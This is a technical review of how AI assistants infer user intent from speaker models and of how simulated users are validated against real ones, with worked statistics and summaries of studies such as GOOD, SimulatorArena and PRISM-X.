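A random guess would give the right gem a probability of 0.25. The person's moves contributed a good deal. They also don't depend on the speaker model, so they can help the assistant correct its reading of the words, as when someone says that it's cold while walking towards the window. In 25 household tasks, such as setting a table, words alone gave the right goal an average probability of 0.37, and words and moves together gave 0.63.

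The researchers wrote the instructions in both studies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based theirs on what they had seen people do in exploratory studies, but the 100 participants only interpreted instructions. The researchers also wrote the examples that show the language model how a command becomes a sentence. The test instructions therefore probably match the model's predictions more closely than a stranger's would. The results are good evidence that the inference works when the speaker model is roughly right, but they provide little evidence about how often it is right.

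For CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used models without assistant training, because assistant training can make a model overconfident and limit it to a few wordings. A model that gives an unexpected hint a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.02 would still be wrong about the cold room, but its odds after three hints would be 8 to 1 against instead of 125 to 1. The paper doesn't compare the two types of model, so we don't know how much this choice helped.

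### A shopper played by a model

GOOD, the system Ma and colleagues built for grocery shopping, relies on the language model much more heavily, because its likelihoods come directly from the model's role-play of a shopper. Those likelihoods therefore reflect all of the model's habits of speech.

Errors in the speaker model also affect the "unspecified goal", the extra candidate that should score highest when the right goal is missing from the list. Suppose the model gives "It's cold in here" a probability of 0.02 from someone who wants the window closed, and 0.04 from someone about whom the prompt reveals nothing. The unspecified goal then scores higher, and the system starts looking for new goals even though the right one was already on the list. This can happen whenever a wording is more typical of people in general than of the model's idea of a person with that goal, which seems likely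 for indirect requests.

Ma and colleagues first tested the inference by itself. They took multiple-choice questions with five answers, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each answer four times, and used the 20 rephrasings as candidate goals. The "utterance" was the original wording of the right answer. The small version of Llama 3 ranked a rephrasing of that answer first 94.4% of the time, and the large version did so 88.3% of the time. Adding the unspecified goal as a candidate lowered these figures only slightly, to 93.2% and 86.4%. So the method is good at recognising a paraphrase, but the test didn't include utterances that hinted at something or left something out.

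In the full test, GPT-4o-mini played the human using ten shopping profiles and five household ones, such as a person with a gluten allergy who needs ingredients for a chocolate cake. People then rated the shopping baskets and the robot's actions. They rated GOOD clearly above a version that kept the same kind of goal list but asked a language model which goal was most likely. GOOD's ratings were not significantly higher than those of a version that had no goals and acted directly from the conversation.

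This test can't reveal whether Llama's model of the speaker is wrong, because the shopper was played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. If both models predict that shoppers explain their wishes in full sentences, Llama's inference will succeed however real shoppers talk. The human raters saw the profile and the result, so they couldn't have noticed the problem either.

### Later tests, and who did the talking

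*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) later used GOOD as a baseline for a robot that helps someone cook and has to guess the recipe. In 967 simulations, the person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and then began to cook. GOOD's best guess was right 56.7% of the time, about the same as the 56.4% for a small language model without Bayesian inference. The paper's own system, BALI, also uses the person's actions. It was right 57.5% of the time without asking questions and 75.2% when it could ask them. The comparison is hard on GOOD, which infers goals from dialogue and had only two words to go on.

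BALI asks a question only when its uncertainty outweighs the disruption of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two possibilities runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (both equally likely). A wrong speaker model could disable this safeguard. After three hints about the cold, the entropy is 0.78 bits under the correct model but 0.07 under the wrong one, so an assistant that followed the same rule with the wrong model would have no reason to ask about the window.

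Ghose and colleagues also tried the robot with three members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. The participants worded their own requests, such as "something quick" and "something healthy". In one case the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred that they were making a salad. This trial is the closest any of these systems has come to a test on real speakers, but three people are far too few to estimate an error rate.

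*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) included many more people but did not test the speaker model, because the people played the assistant. The 50 participants questioned simulated shoppers for up to 15 turns and ranked the right product first among 15 in 48% of sessions. This result measures how well people understand simulated speakers, not how well an assistant understands real ones.

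Sometimes the wrong assumption is in the prompt rather than in the model's training. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers beliefs and goals, prompts a language model to judge whether an utterance is likely. According to the prompt, a speaker who wants to help is likely to say things that "strictly" reflect what they believe, and a speaker who wants to hinder is likely to say things that don't. Under that rule, a friend who praises a dry cake to be kind would seem to want to hinder.

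### Agreement with human listeners

A model can agree with people's interpretations and still be wrong about their behaviour, as *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found for choices. The correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between these maze systems and human observers may therefore be weaker support for the underlying speaker model than they appear.

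In their first experiment, five models predicted how people had chosen in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that wins the most money on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions correlated only moderately with people's real choices (0.61). When the researchers asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

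In the second experiment, the models and people instead inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people also assuming that others choose rationally. Because the model and the human judges share this mistaken assumption, comparing them can't reveal the mistake. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation fell to 0.87, but the model was still closer to people than to any theory of rational choice.

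These experiments involved no speech and used models from 2024. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences, but often still make rational ones in tasks about beliefs. Their study concerns the models' own choices, which may differ from what the models predict others would choose.

The connection to speech is my inference, but a plausible one. A rational speaker who wants a window closed has little reason to mention the temperature, unless asking directly would be rude. If a model and a panel of human judges both assume that people ask for what they want, they will wrongly agree that a hint was small talk. A test therefore needs to compare the inference with what the speaker wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also made this comparison, since they knew the right gem, but the speaker in their test was a planned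 character.

### Asking for the intent directly

A developer could avoid speaker models and ask a language model what the person wants, which doesn't require it to predict anyone's exact words. A model that never hints when it plays a user may still have learned from novels and advice columns what "It's cold in here" often means.

The published comparisons mostly favour Bayesian inference, but they are weak evidence about today's models. GPT-4V hardly did better than chance in the maze, perhaps because it was bad at planning routes from a picture. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate descriptions of a game show into code, and a planner to infer which trophy a player was after. This matched people's judgments better than GPT-4's direct answers did, but the task was again about keys and doors, and nobody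 in it spoke. In the GOOD comparison, asking for the most likely goal did worse than scoring the shopper's words, and acting directly on the conversation did about as well as scoring.

There is some evidence that models can interpret incomplete instructions without a separate speaker model. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed building instructions that left out details, and all three filled the gaps from context without being shown how. Like people, they were more certain of their interpretation with a speaker who relied on context than with a literal one. So they adjusted at least their confidence to the speaker, which a fixed P(u | g) can't do.

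A direct answer has its own drawbacks, because it contains a prior that nobody chose. If the clinic knows that cancellations double in August, it can put that number into Bayes' rule, but with a direct answer it can only tell the language model and hope that the answer changes by the right amount. Models may not combine such information consistently. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a way to check this that would also work for intents. The researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that one of two people at a hospital is a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked separately for the prior, the likelihoods and the final probability. They then compared the stated final probability with the one that follows from the model's own numbers.

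The two methods probably fail in different cases, so it is useful to notice when they disagree. If the speaker model puts the chance of a request at 17% and the direct answer is 60%, the assistant has a good reason to ask about the window. Nobody has tested this combination on real speakers.

### Intent recognisers trained on simulated sentences

Many assistants infer intent with a classifier trained on labelled sentences instead of calculating P(u | g). When real sentences are scarce, a language model can write them, and the speaker model's error then enters through the training data. Suppose the model simulates 100 people who want the window closed and 100 who are making small talk. Together they say "It's cold in here" 12 times, and only 2 of those are labelled "close the window". A classifier that fits this data well will give the sentence a 17% chance of being a request, the same wrong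 answer as before.

Training a classifier on simulated sentences can bring back errors that cancel in Bayes' rule. If a simulator misspells words one-fiftieth as often as real people do under every intent, the likelihood ratio is unaffected. But a training set of a few hundred simulated sentences may then contain no misspelled hints, so the classifier must rely on what it learned from correctly spelled sentences. Variety of style should therefore matter more for training than for scoring.

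*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) supports this. Using its synthetic dialogues, a Llama classifier reached 90.7% and 93.3% of its accuracy with human-annotated data on two datasets, and a much smaller classifier reached 86.3% and 89.6%. The paper concludes that variety of style matters even more in real applications than in academic benchmarks, because real users' messages are less uniform. A loss of 7% to 14% may be acceptable to a company that has no data. But these figures are averages, and people who hint or write unusually could account for most of the loss.

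Cleaning the data can make this worse. A language model that writes sentences for a named intent will sometimes produce one that fits another intent equally well, and *How DDAIR you?* (2026) presents a method to find and repair such sentences. Repairing them makes sense when they are mistakes, but real messages are often ambiguous too. "I can't make Tuesday" is a normal thing for a patient to write. A clinic that removed all such sentences would be training its classifier as if patients never wrote them.

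Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, built a chatbot for a database design course at a French university. It looks for certain verbs, connectives and sentence patterns to decide whether a student wants a definition, an explanation, an example, a comparison or the name of a concept. They tested it on 96 questions the teacher had made up and 195 that 24 students had really asked. When the chatbot matched a student's question to a purpose and a concept, the match was right 73% of the time, but its coverage was limited. Brisson and colleagues conclude that the detection needs more work.

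The window example suggests that rules that depend on explicit signals will have gaps, since a student who only hints gives few of them. However, the overall figures don't show whether the chatbot mainly missed indirect questions. Its expectations also came from fixed rules instead of simulated sentences, so the results are only indirect evidence about speaker models.

Training on synthetic sentences can produce good results. *Large Language Model Data Generation for Enhanced Intent Recognition in German Speech* (2025) trained recognisers on text from ChatGPT and two other models, and they remained accurate on real recordings they hadn't trained on. A baseline trained only on the small set of real recordings had low accuracy, probably because its vocabulary was too limited. Spoken commands to a home assistant may also be an easy case, since most people have learned to give them explicitly.

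Real sentences can also come from the wrong situation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an intent model trained on 13,000 opening messages people had sent to other people and tested on 1,357 they had sent to chatbots. If people write differently to a machine, P(u | g) changes even though every message is genuine. The clinic's old emails to its receptionist would have the same problem.

### Assistants that practise on simulated users

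An assistant can also learn to find out what people want by questioning simulated users. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to deep research agents, which may browse the web for half an hour before delivering a report and so waste a lot of time if they misunderstand the request.

The researchers started with 50 detailed research tasks and removed details to make each request vague. The removed details became things that the user wants but hasn't said, and the researchers added further wants from the criteria for grading the reports. A language model wrote 2,347 turns of dialogue from these, and the assistant trained on them. In another stage, the assistant practised with a simulated user that rejects repeated or irrelevant questions and answers all others from its list of wants.

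| Clarifying assistant | Questions that matched something the user wanted | Share of the user's wants that it found |
|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| IntentRL without practice on the simulated user | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Learn-to-Ask, the best earlier method | 21.1% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI's built-in questions | 11.3% | 7.0% |

(The two columns are swapped in the paper's formal definitions, but the order here matches its analysis.) The research reports also improved. With Alibaba's agent, the overall score rose from 39.4 to 43.7.

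All the answers used to produce these results came from simulated users. The difference between the first two rows shows how much the assistant gained from practising with the simulator that later tested it, and real users might not reward the same behaviour. The simulated user has a complete list of wants from the start, including some taken from the grading criteria, so it can answer questions a real person has never thought about. It also never gets tired. Luo and colleagues found that reports were best after nine questions, but a person may well stop after three.

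The best evidence that the choice of simulated user matters to real people is Suh and colleagues' experiment, in which people preferred the assistant that had trained with a user model. But the experiment measured preference, so it doesn't show whether that assistant was better at working out what people wanted.

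## Which tests of a simulator can be trusted?

A simulator can pass one test and fail another. UserLM-8B came closest to real users on most of realsim's dimensions, but many prompted models were better at playing τ-bench customers. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has content validity if its conversations resemble real ones, and concurrent validity if it leads to the same assessment of an assistant as real users do. Researchers often check only concurrent validity, but a simulator can have it without content validity. As a simulated customer in τ-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about the right success rates but sounded very little like a real customer.

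| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model judges | Simulated conversations, ideally with real ones for comparison | Messages that look odd by themselves | A simulator that always writes the same plausible message |
| Discriminator | Many real and simulated messages from similar conversations | Any regular difference, important or not | A simulator whose faults the classifier is too weak to find |
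| Perplexity | Real messages, their intents and the model's probabilities | Real wordings that the model considers very unlikely | A model that often writes things nobody would say |
| Comparison of whole distributions | Hundreds or thousands of conversations of each kind | Behaviour that is too common or too rare | A simulator that behaves in the right ways on the wrong tasks |
| Agreement with real users' scores or rankings | Real users' results with the same assistants | Wrong success rates (scores) or a wrong order (rankings) | Errors that cancel out (scores) or are the same for every assistant (rankings) |
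| Effect test | Real users in at least two conditions | Reactions that are missing or too strong | A simulator with the same bias in every condition |
| Knowledge check | Evidence of what such people know beforehand | Terms and facts the speaker couldn't have known | A simulator that avoids the terms but still uses the knowledge |

### Judges and discriminators

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was real. They showed each pair in both orders because model judges tend to favour one position. An accuracy of 50% means the judge can't tell the two apart, which could be because the simulator is good or because the judge is bad. Model judges are a doubtful choice for this test, since simulators trained to score well with one became less natural.

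A discriminator can find faults that a judge of single messages would miss, because it learns how common each kind of message is. In the example of the dentist's patients, it could label the long, polite request as simulated and everything else as real. It would then be right about 80 of the 100 real messages and 90 of the 100 simulated ones, or 85% overall. No other rule does better. With equal numbers of real and simulated messages,

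Best possible accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

and the distance in that example was 0.70. An actual classifier may fall short of the best possible one. High accuracy on new messages is therefore good evidence of a gap, but low accuracy doesn't show that there is none. Gul and colleagues' strictest discriminator gave UserLM-2.0 a much lower score than the general-purpose detector Pangram did. Pangram has trouble with short texts, so they joined each user's messages together until they had more than 100 words, which may have hidden how short the individual messages were.

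High accuracy also doesn't show that the gap matters, since a discriminator may rely on something as trivial as long dashes.

### What perplexity misses

A model that treats fragments or hints as almost impossible has a high perplexity on real messages if people write them often.

The opposite fault, writing things nobody would say, hardly affects perplexity. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly half the time and writes something nobody would say the other half. Each real message then gets half its true probability. For a message of 20 pieces, that multiplies perplexity by 2^(1/20), an increase of about 3.5%. Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.42 for UserLM-8B. The same increase would bring it only to 7.68, even though half of the simulated messages would be useless. A developer who wants to generate conversations must therefore also examine samples. Perplexities are also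 comparable only between models that divide text into the same pieces.

### Comparing whole distributions

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked for both faults at once. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described how the user in each conversation made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background information and expressed themselves, and what each message did, such as inform, request or agree. A program converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and sorted the lists into 500 clusters. The researchers then compared how real and simulated conversations were spread over the clusters.

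Three clusters are enough to show the calculation. These numbers are invented:

| Behaviour | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 50% | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Complete, polite requests | 40% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Thanks and small talk | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users | 0 | 0.109 | 0.066 | 0.010 |

Let P(c) and Q(c) be the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

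KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_c P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

For simulator A, this is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or 0.80 − 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.53. It is high mainly because A seldom writes the terse commands that half of real users write. Swapping P and Q gives 0.41, and this version mainly penalises what A adds, such as the small talk. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines the two concerns by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

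JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

For A, M is 30%, 50% and 20%, and JS is (0.097 + 0.121) / 2 = 0.109. JS reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the distributions don't overlap.

The last column shows why it can help to combine simulators. A is too wordy and B is too terse, so a developer who picks one of them at random for each conversation gets a mixture much closer to real users than either. Mehri and colleagues tried this with real simulators:

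| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

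Combining two simulators brings small gains. The best pair for coding lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, and two simulators that behaved alike did worse together than the better one alone. Many simulators do behave alike. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than any simulator's divergence from people. An assistant's success with five prompted simulators is therefore much weaker evidence than success in five independent tests would be.

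The ranking of the simulators is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them and real users. The ranking stayed much the same when Mehri and colleagues changed the clustering method, the number of clusters or the program that produced the numbers. People also agreed with the clusters, picking the odd one out 86.7% of the time when given three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. But when the researchers compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator seemed close to real users. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible, but it means that the size of the gap depends heavily on what the describing model includes in its descriptions.

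As in realsim, some of the gap may also come from the assistants, because the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model from 2026. Both groups of real users in the first row had used the old chatbots, so that row doesn't show how much changing the assistant contributes. UserLM-8B again had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat.

Another limitation, which matters more for intent inference, is that the clusters pool all the goals within coding or writing, so opposite errors on different goals can cancel out, as they can in the τ-bench counts. To test P(u | g), researchers would have to compare the distributions for each kind of goal separately, which takes many more conversations.

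### Do simulated ratings follow real ones?

Many developers mainly want to know which assistant is better, so they need a simulator that favours the same assistants as people do. For SimulatorArena, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants about maths problems or documents that they had chosen themselves, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. Dou and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings for single conversations, for 27 groups (each assistant with each difficulty level or type of document), and for the nine assistants overall.

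| Rank correlation with people's ratings | Conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no user profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, profile of how the user interacts | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no user profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where profiles of real users raised the correlation to 0.7 or more, and conclude that simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation. But a developer choosing an assistant needs the last column. For maths, even the simulator without a profile ranked the assistants almost as people did. For documents, neither simulator did, but this says little about the simulators, because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and the order of those seven was mostly chance. The other two, both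 small Phi-3 models, got 7.45 and 5.92. An ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93 for the simulator with the full profile, mainly because it also gave low ratings to bad assistants. So the simulator could identify a clearly bad document assistant, but the data can't show whether it could choose among good ones.

The profiles also came from the same conversations that the simulator had to reproduce, which probably raised the correlations. And a simulator's messages could become more like the real messages without its ratings becoming more like the real ratings.

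A high correlation can also hide a constant bias. Suppose people give three assistants average ratings of 6, 7 and 8, and simulated users give them 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is 1, but every simulated rating is 2 points too high. A clinic that launches any assistant rated above 7.5 would launch all three based on the simulated ratings, instead of only the third.

SimulatorArena's correlations can't reveal this kind of bias, because Dou and colleagues adjusted for how generous each person was before computing them. The unadjusted averages suggest some bias. People rated GPT-4o mini 7.56 as a maths tutor, while simulated users rated it 8.56. For Mistral Large 2, the ratings were 7.20 and 8.08. However, the two groups worked on different sets of problems, which may explain part of the difference.

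A simulator of search users may judge answers well but still ask questions that are too easy. When Zerhoudi and colleagues' simulator judged which passages were relevant, its judgments ranked search systems much as the official ones did, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.91. But when a prompted simulator wrote the questions, the systems found something relevant on 57% of the turns where real users had found nothing.

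The outcome calibration error compares success rates directly, so it can detect a constant bias.

### When realism and effects come apart

When a developer only wants the difference between two assistants, a bias that is the same for both does no harm, but small errors in opposite directions do. If a simulator's score is 4 points too high with the first assistant and 4 points too low with the second, the simulator is fairly realistic with each, but its estimate of the difference is off by 8 points.

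*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how often this happens, using survey experiments instead of conversations. The largest experiment randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions meant to encourage climate action, or to none. Three small language models used each person's profile and the text of the intervention to predict the person's beliefs, support for climate policies, and actions, which the experiment measured in trees planted.

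| Predictions from | Average error for each person (points out of 100) | Average error in the interventions' effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two simple regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models shown six similar people's answers | 22.8–25.0 | Higher than without them in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models told to reason from values to actions | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

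The language models predicted individuals nearly as well as the regressions did, but their estimates of the effects had twice the error. A researcher who chose the prompt that best predicted individuals would have picked the one with six examples, which raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in the effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Across countries, accuracy in predicting individuals was almost unrelated to accuracy in estimating effects (rank correlation 0.10).

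This is strong evidence against using individual accuracy to choose a simulator for experiments. It is weaker evidence about realism in general, because a model can lower its average error per person by giving everyone a typical answer. A simulator with a realistic spread of answers could therefore score worse. It would also help to know how well a guess of no effect would have done.

PRISM-X looks more encouraging at first. Kirk and colleagues also had the participants and their simulated versions rank the four assistants. Among people, an assistant's odds of being ranked first rose by about 15% for every 100 extra characters, 18% for each point of sycophancy and 33% for each point of specificity. These effects didn't differ significantly among simulated users. However, assistants that acted more like a friend did better with people but slightly worse with simulated users.

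The simulated users also ranked the four assistants correctly overall, but they picked the favourite of the person they were playing only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was partly because they ranked the assistant listed first as best in 44.9% of cases and the one listed last in only 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the listing order, so this bias cancelled out in the averages, but it would have invalidated a test in which the developer's own assistant always came first.

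The two studies measure different kinds of effect, which may explain why one looks better. A simulated user in PRISM-X reads four conversations and picks the best, and the qualities that matter are in the text. Li and Ji's models had to predict what people would later do. When the researchers reversed an intervention's message, GPT-4o-mini's predictions about beliefs generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions about actions showed no consistent pattern. A simulator may therefore be better at predicting which answer people will prefer than at predicting whether they will leave, buy or follow the advice. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in models, topics and methods.

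PRISM-X also shows that a simulator can rate assistants by roughly the same standards as people and still bring out behaviour that people wouldn't. Real users who became more sycophantic made the assistant's next reply more sycophantic (a coefficient of 0.151), while simulated users who did so made it less sycophantic (−0.084).

For conversations, the most useful effect tests measure users' reactions directly, as the stance gap does for disagreement and ConvApparel does for reactions to a bad assistant. These tests still depend on how accurately a program labels the reactions. On a public collection of disagreements, Huang's labelling model found only about 45% of them. If it misses the same share of pushback from real and simulated users, every measured difference shrinks in proportion. If it misses more of the terse pushback that real users write, they will seem less reactive than they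 are.

### What the speaker could have known

Tests of what simulated users know need evidence from people who haven't yet seen the answer. For search queries, tracing each concept to its source took about a hundred human queries per topic. Realsim offers an easier method that works for conversations. A language model lists what each user seems to know and not know, and a program compares the lists for real and simulated users. This can show that the two groups differ, but not which one knows more. Language models are also poor judges of what people know.

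Both methods examine only what the speaker says. A simulated patient can avoid the word "abscess" and still mention exactly the three symptoms that identify one. Bean and colleagues' medical experiment came closer to detecting this, because it compared how often real and simulated patients got the right diagnosis.

### Ceilings, groups and new situations

These scores mean little without a measure of how much people agree with each other. In SimulatorArena, when two people used the same assistant on the same document topic, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. Dou and colleagues don't report how well one person's ratings predict another's, so a correlation of 0.33 between single conversations may be close to the best any simulator could achieve, or far from it.

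The right ceiling depends on what information the simulator has. In PRISM-X, people's own ratings identified the assistant they ranked first 68.8% of the time, which is a ceiling for a perfect copy of the person. A simulator that has only a profile should be compared with another person fitting that profile, who would presumably do worse. Sample size also matters, because chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.025 over 500 clusters between two groups of 5,000 conversations from the same population. The two groups of real users in Mehri and colleagues' study differed by about that much, so for this test they were practically identical.

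An average over everyone can also hide a large error for a small group. In Seshadri and colleagues' shopping tasks, the agent succeeded with 50% of simulated customers, compared with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. If nine in ten participants had spoken Standard American English and the rest AAVE, the overall human rate would have been 49.5%. The simulator would have looked almost perfect despite overestimating the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than 10 points. Each group needs its own human sample and its own ceiling, because results for small groups vary more by chance.

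*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes why a simulator that passes every test in one setting may still fail in another. One reason is that a model that saw published results during training may reproduce them without being able to predict new ones. In one review, only one of 53 studies that compared models with people tested the models on new scenarios. WildChat and τ-bench are public, so newer simulators may have been trained on them.

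A simulator's results also depend on the task. HumanLM's released version practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations, but a version of HumanLM did very poorly as a τ-bench customer. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports results for two new simulators on several separate benchmarks, which is better than relying on one. Even within a single benchmark, its smaller simulator scored 74.4 for conversation but 63.7 overall.

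A new assistant can be the hardest change for a simulator to handle, because each reply takes the conversation further from the ones the simulator was trained or tested on. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, for simulators trained on labels from finished conversations, changing the assistant can make the variance of the results grow geometrically. Developers test assistants because they keep changing them, so they need some new human data after each change.

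### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Fortunately, that human sample can be fairly small if it is used to correct the simulator instead of just to approve it. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose n real people use an assistant. The simulator plays those same people, and also N others. The corrected estimate is

Estimate = Ȳ − λ · (f̄ₙ − f̄_N)

Here Ȳ is the average result for the real people, f̄ₙ is the average for their simulated versions, and f̄_N is the average for the other simulated people. λ is the weight given to the simulations, set to make the estimate as precise as possible.

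Suppose the dentist's assistant succeeds with 60 of 100 real patients, 75% of their simulated versions and 80% of 1,000 other simulated patients. The simulator is too easy by 15 points, but the gap between 75% and 80% suggests that the 100 patients had slightly harder requests than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate for all patients is 60 − (75 − 80) = 65%. With λ = 0.5, it is 62.5%. The 15-point excess doesn't distort the estimate, because it raises both simulated averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

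The method doesn't assume the simulator is accurate, but Hullman and colleagues list other conditions. The real and the additional simulated people must come from the same population, or the researchers must know how to reweight them. The simulator must not have been trained on either sample, and both samples must be large enough for the usual statistical approximations. If the 100 patients are all young volunteers, the correction won't be right for older patients. The method would also fail if researchers drew each profile from the patient's finished conversation, because the other 1,000 patients have no conversations.

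The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions would have been. For a simple average, the size of the gain follows from the correlation ρ between simulated and real results, person by person:

Equivalent number of real people = n / [1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)]

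With ten times as many simulated people as real ones, a correlation of 0.35 gives a gain of about 13%. SimulatorArena's best correlations for single conversations are close to 0.35, so they would give similar gains. The higher correlation of 0.77 for groups doesn't increase the gain. A correlation of 0.7 for single conversations would give a gain of 80%.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to simulators whose errors don't follow a straight line, for example because they exaggerate only extreme answers. But every version still needs real people. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, concludes that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. The correction applies to a single number, such as a success rate, and doesn't change the simulator's messages, so it doesn't help someone who wants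 to train an assistant on those messages or infer what one patient meant.

### Different tests for scoring and generating

A model used only to score people's words doesn't need to write convincing messages, so tests in which judges or discriminators try to tell its messages from real ones are mostly irrelevant. Perplexity is more relevant, but it measures only how well the model predicts the words given the speaker's true intent. A better test has the model compute the probability of each plausible intent behind real messages, where the true intent is known from another source. Of the intents the model gives a probability of 60%, about 60% should be correct. Researchers should check this separately for hints, incomplete requests and each group of speakers, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still misjudge the intents of people who write unusually.

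The dentist's clinic could do this with its own appointment book, which shows who moved their visit and who cancelled. The clinic could collect every message like "I can't make Tuesday" and compare the share of senders who moved their visit with the speaker model's estimate. The book isn't a perfect record of what patients first wanted, because some will have changed their minds during the conversation, but it doesn't depend on how they worded their messages.

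The right test for a simulator that generates conversations depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know how often an assistant will succeed should compare simulated and real success rates in each group of users, then correct the simulated result. A developer choosing between two assistants needs an effect test with real users and two assistants that differ in a similar way. A simulator used for training should produce a realistic variety of behaviour, which a comparison of distributions can measure, but whether people prefer the assistant it helped to train is better evidence. A discriminator is an easy first check in all three cases, provided that someone examines which features it used to identify the simulated users.
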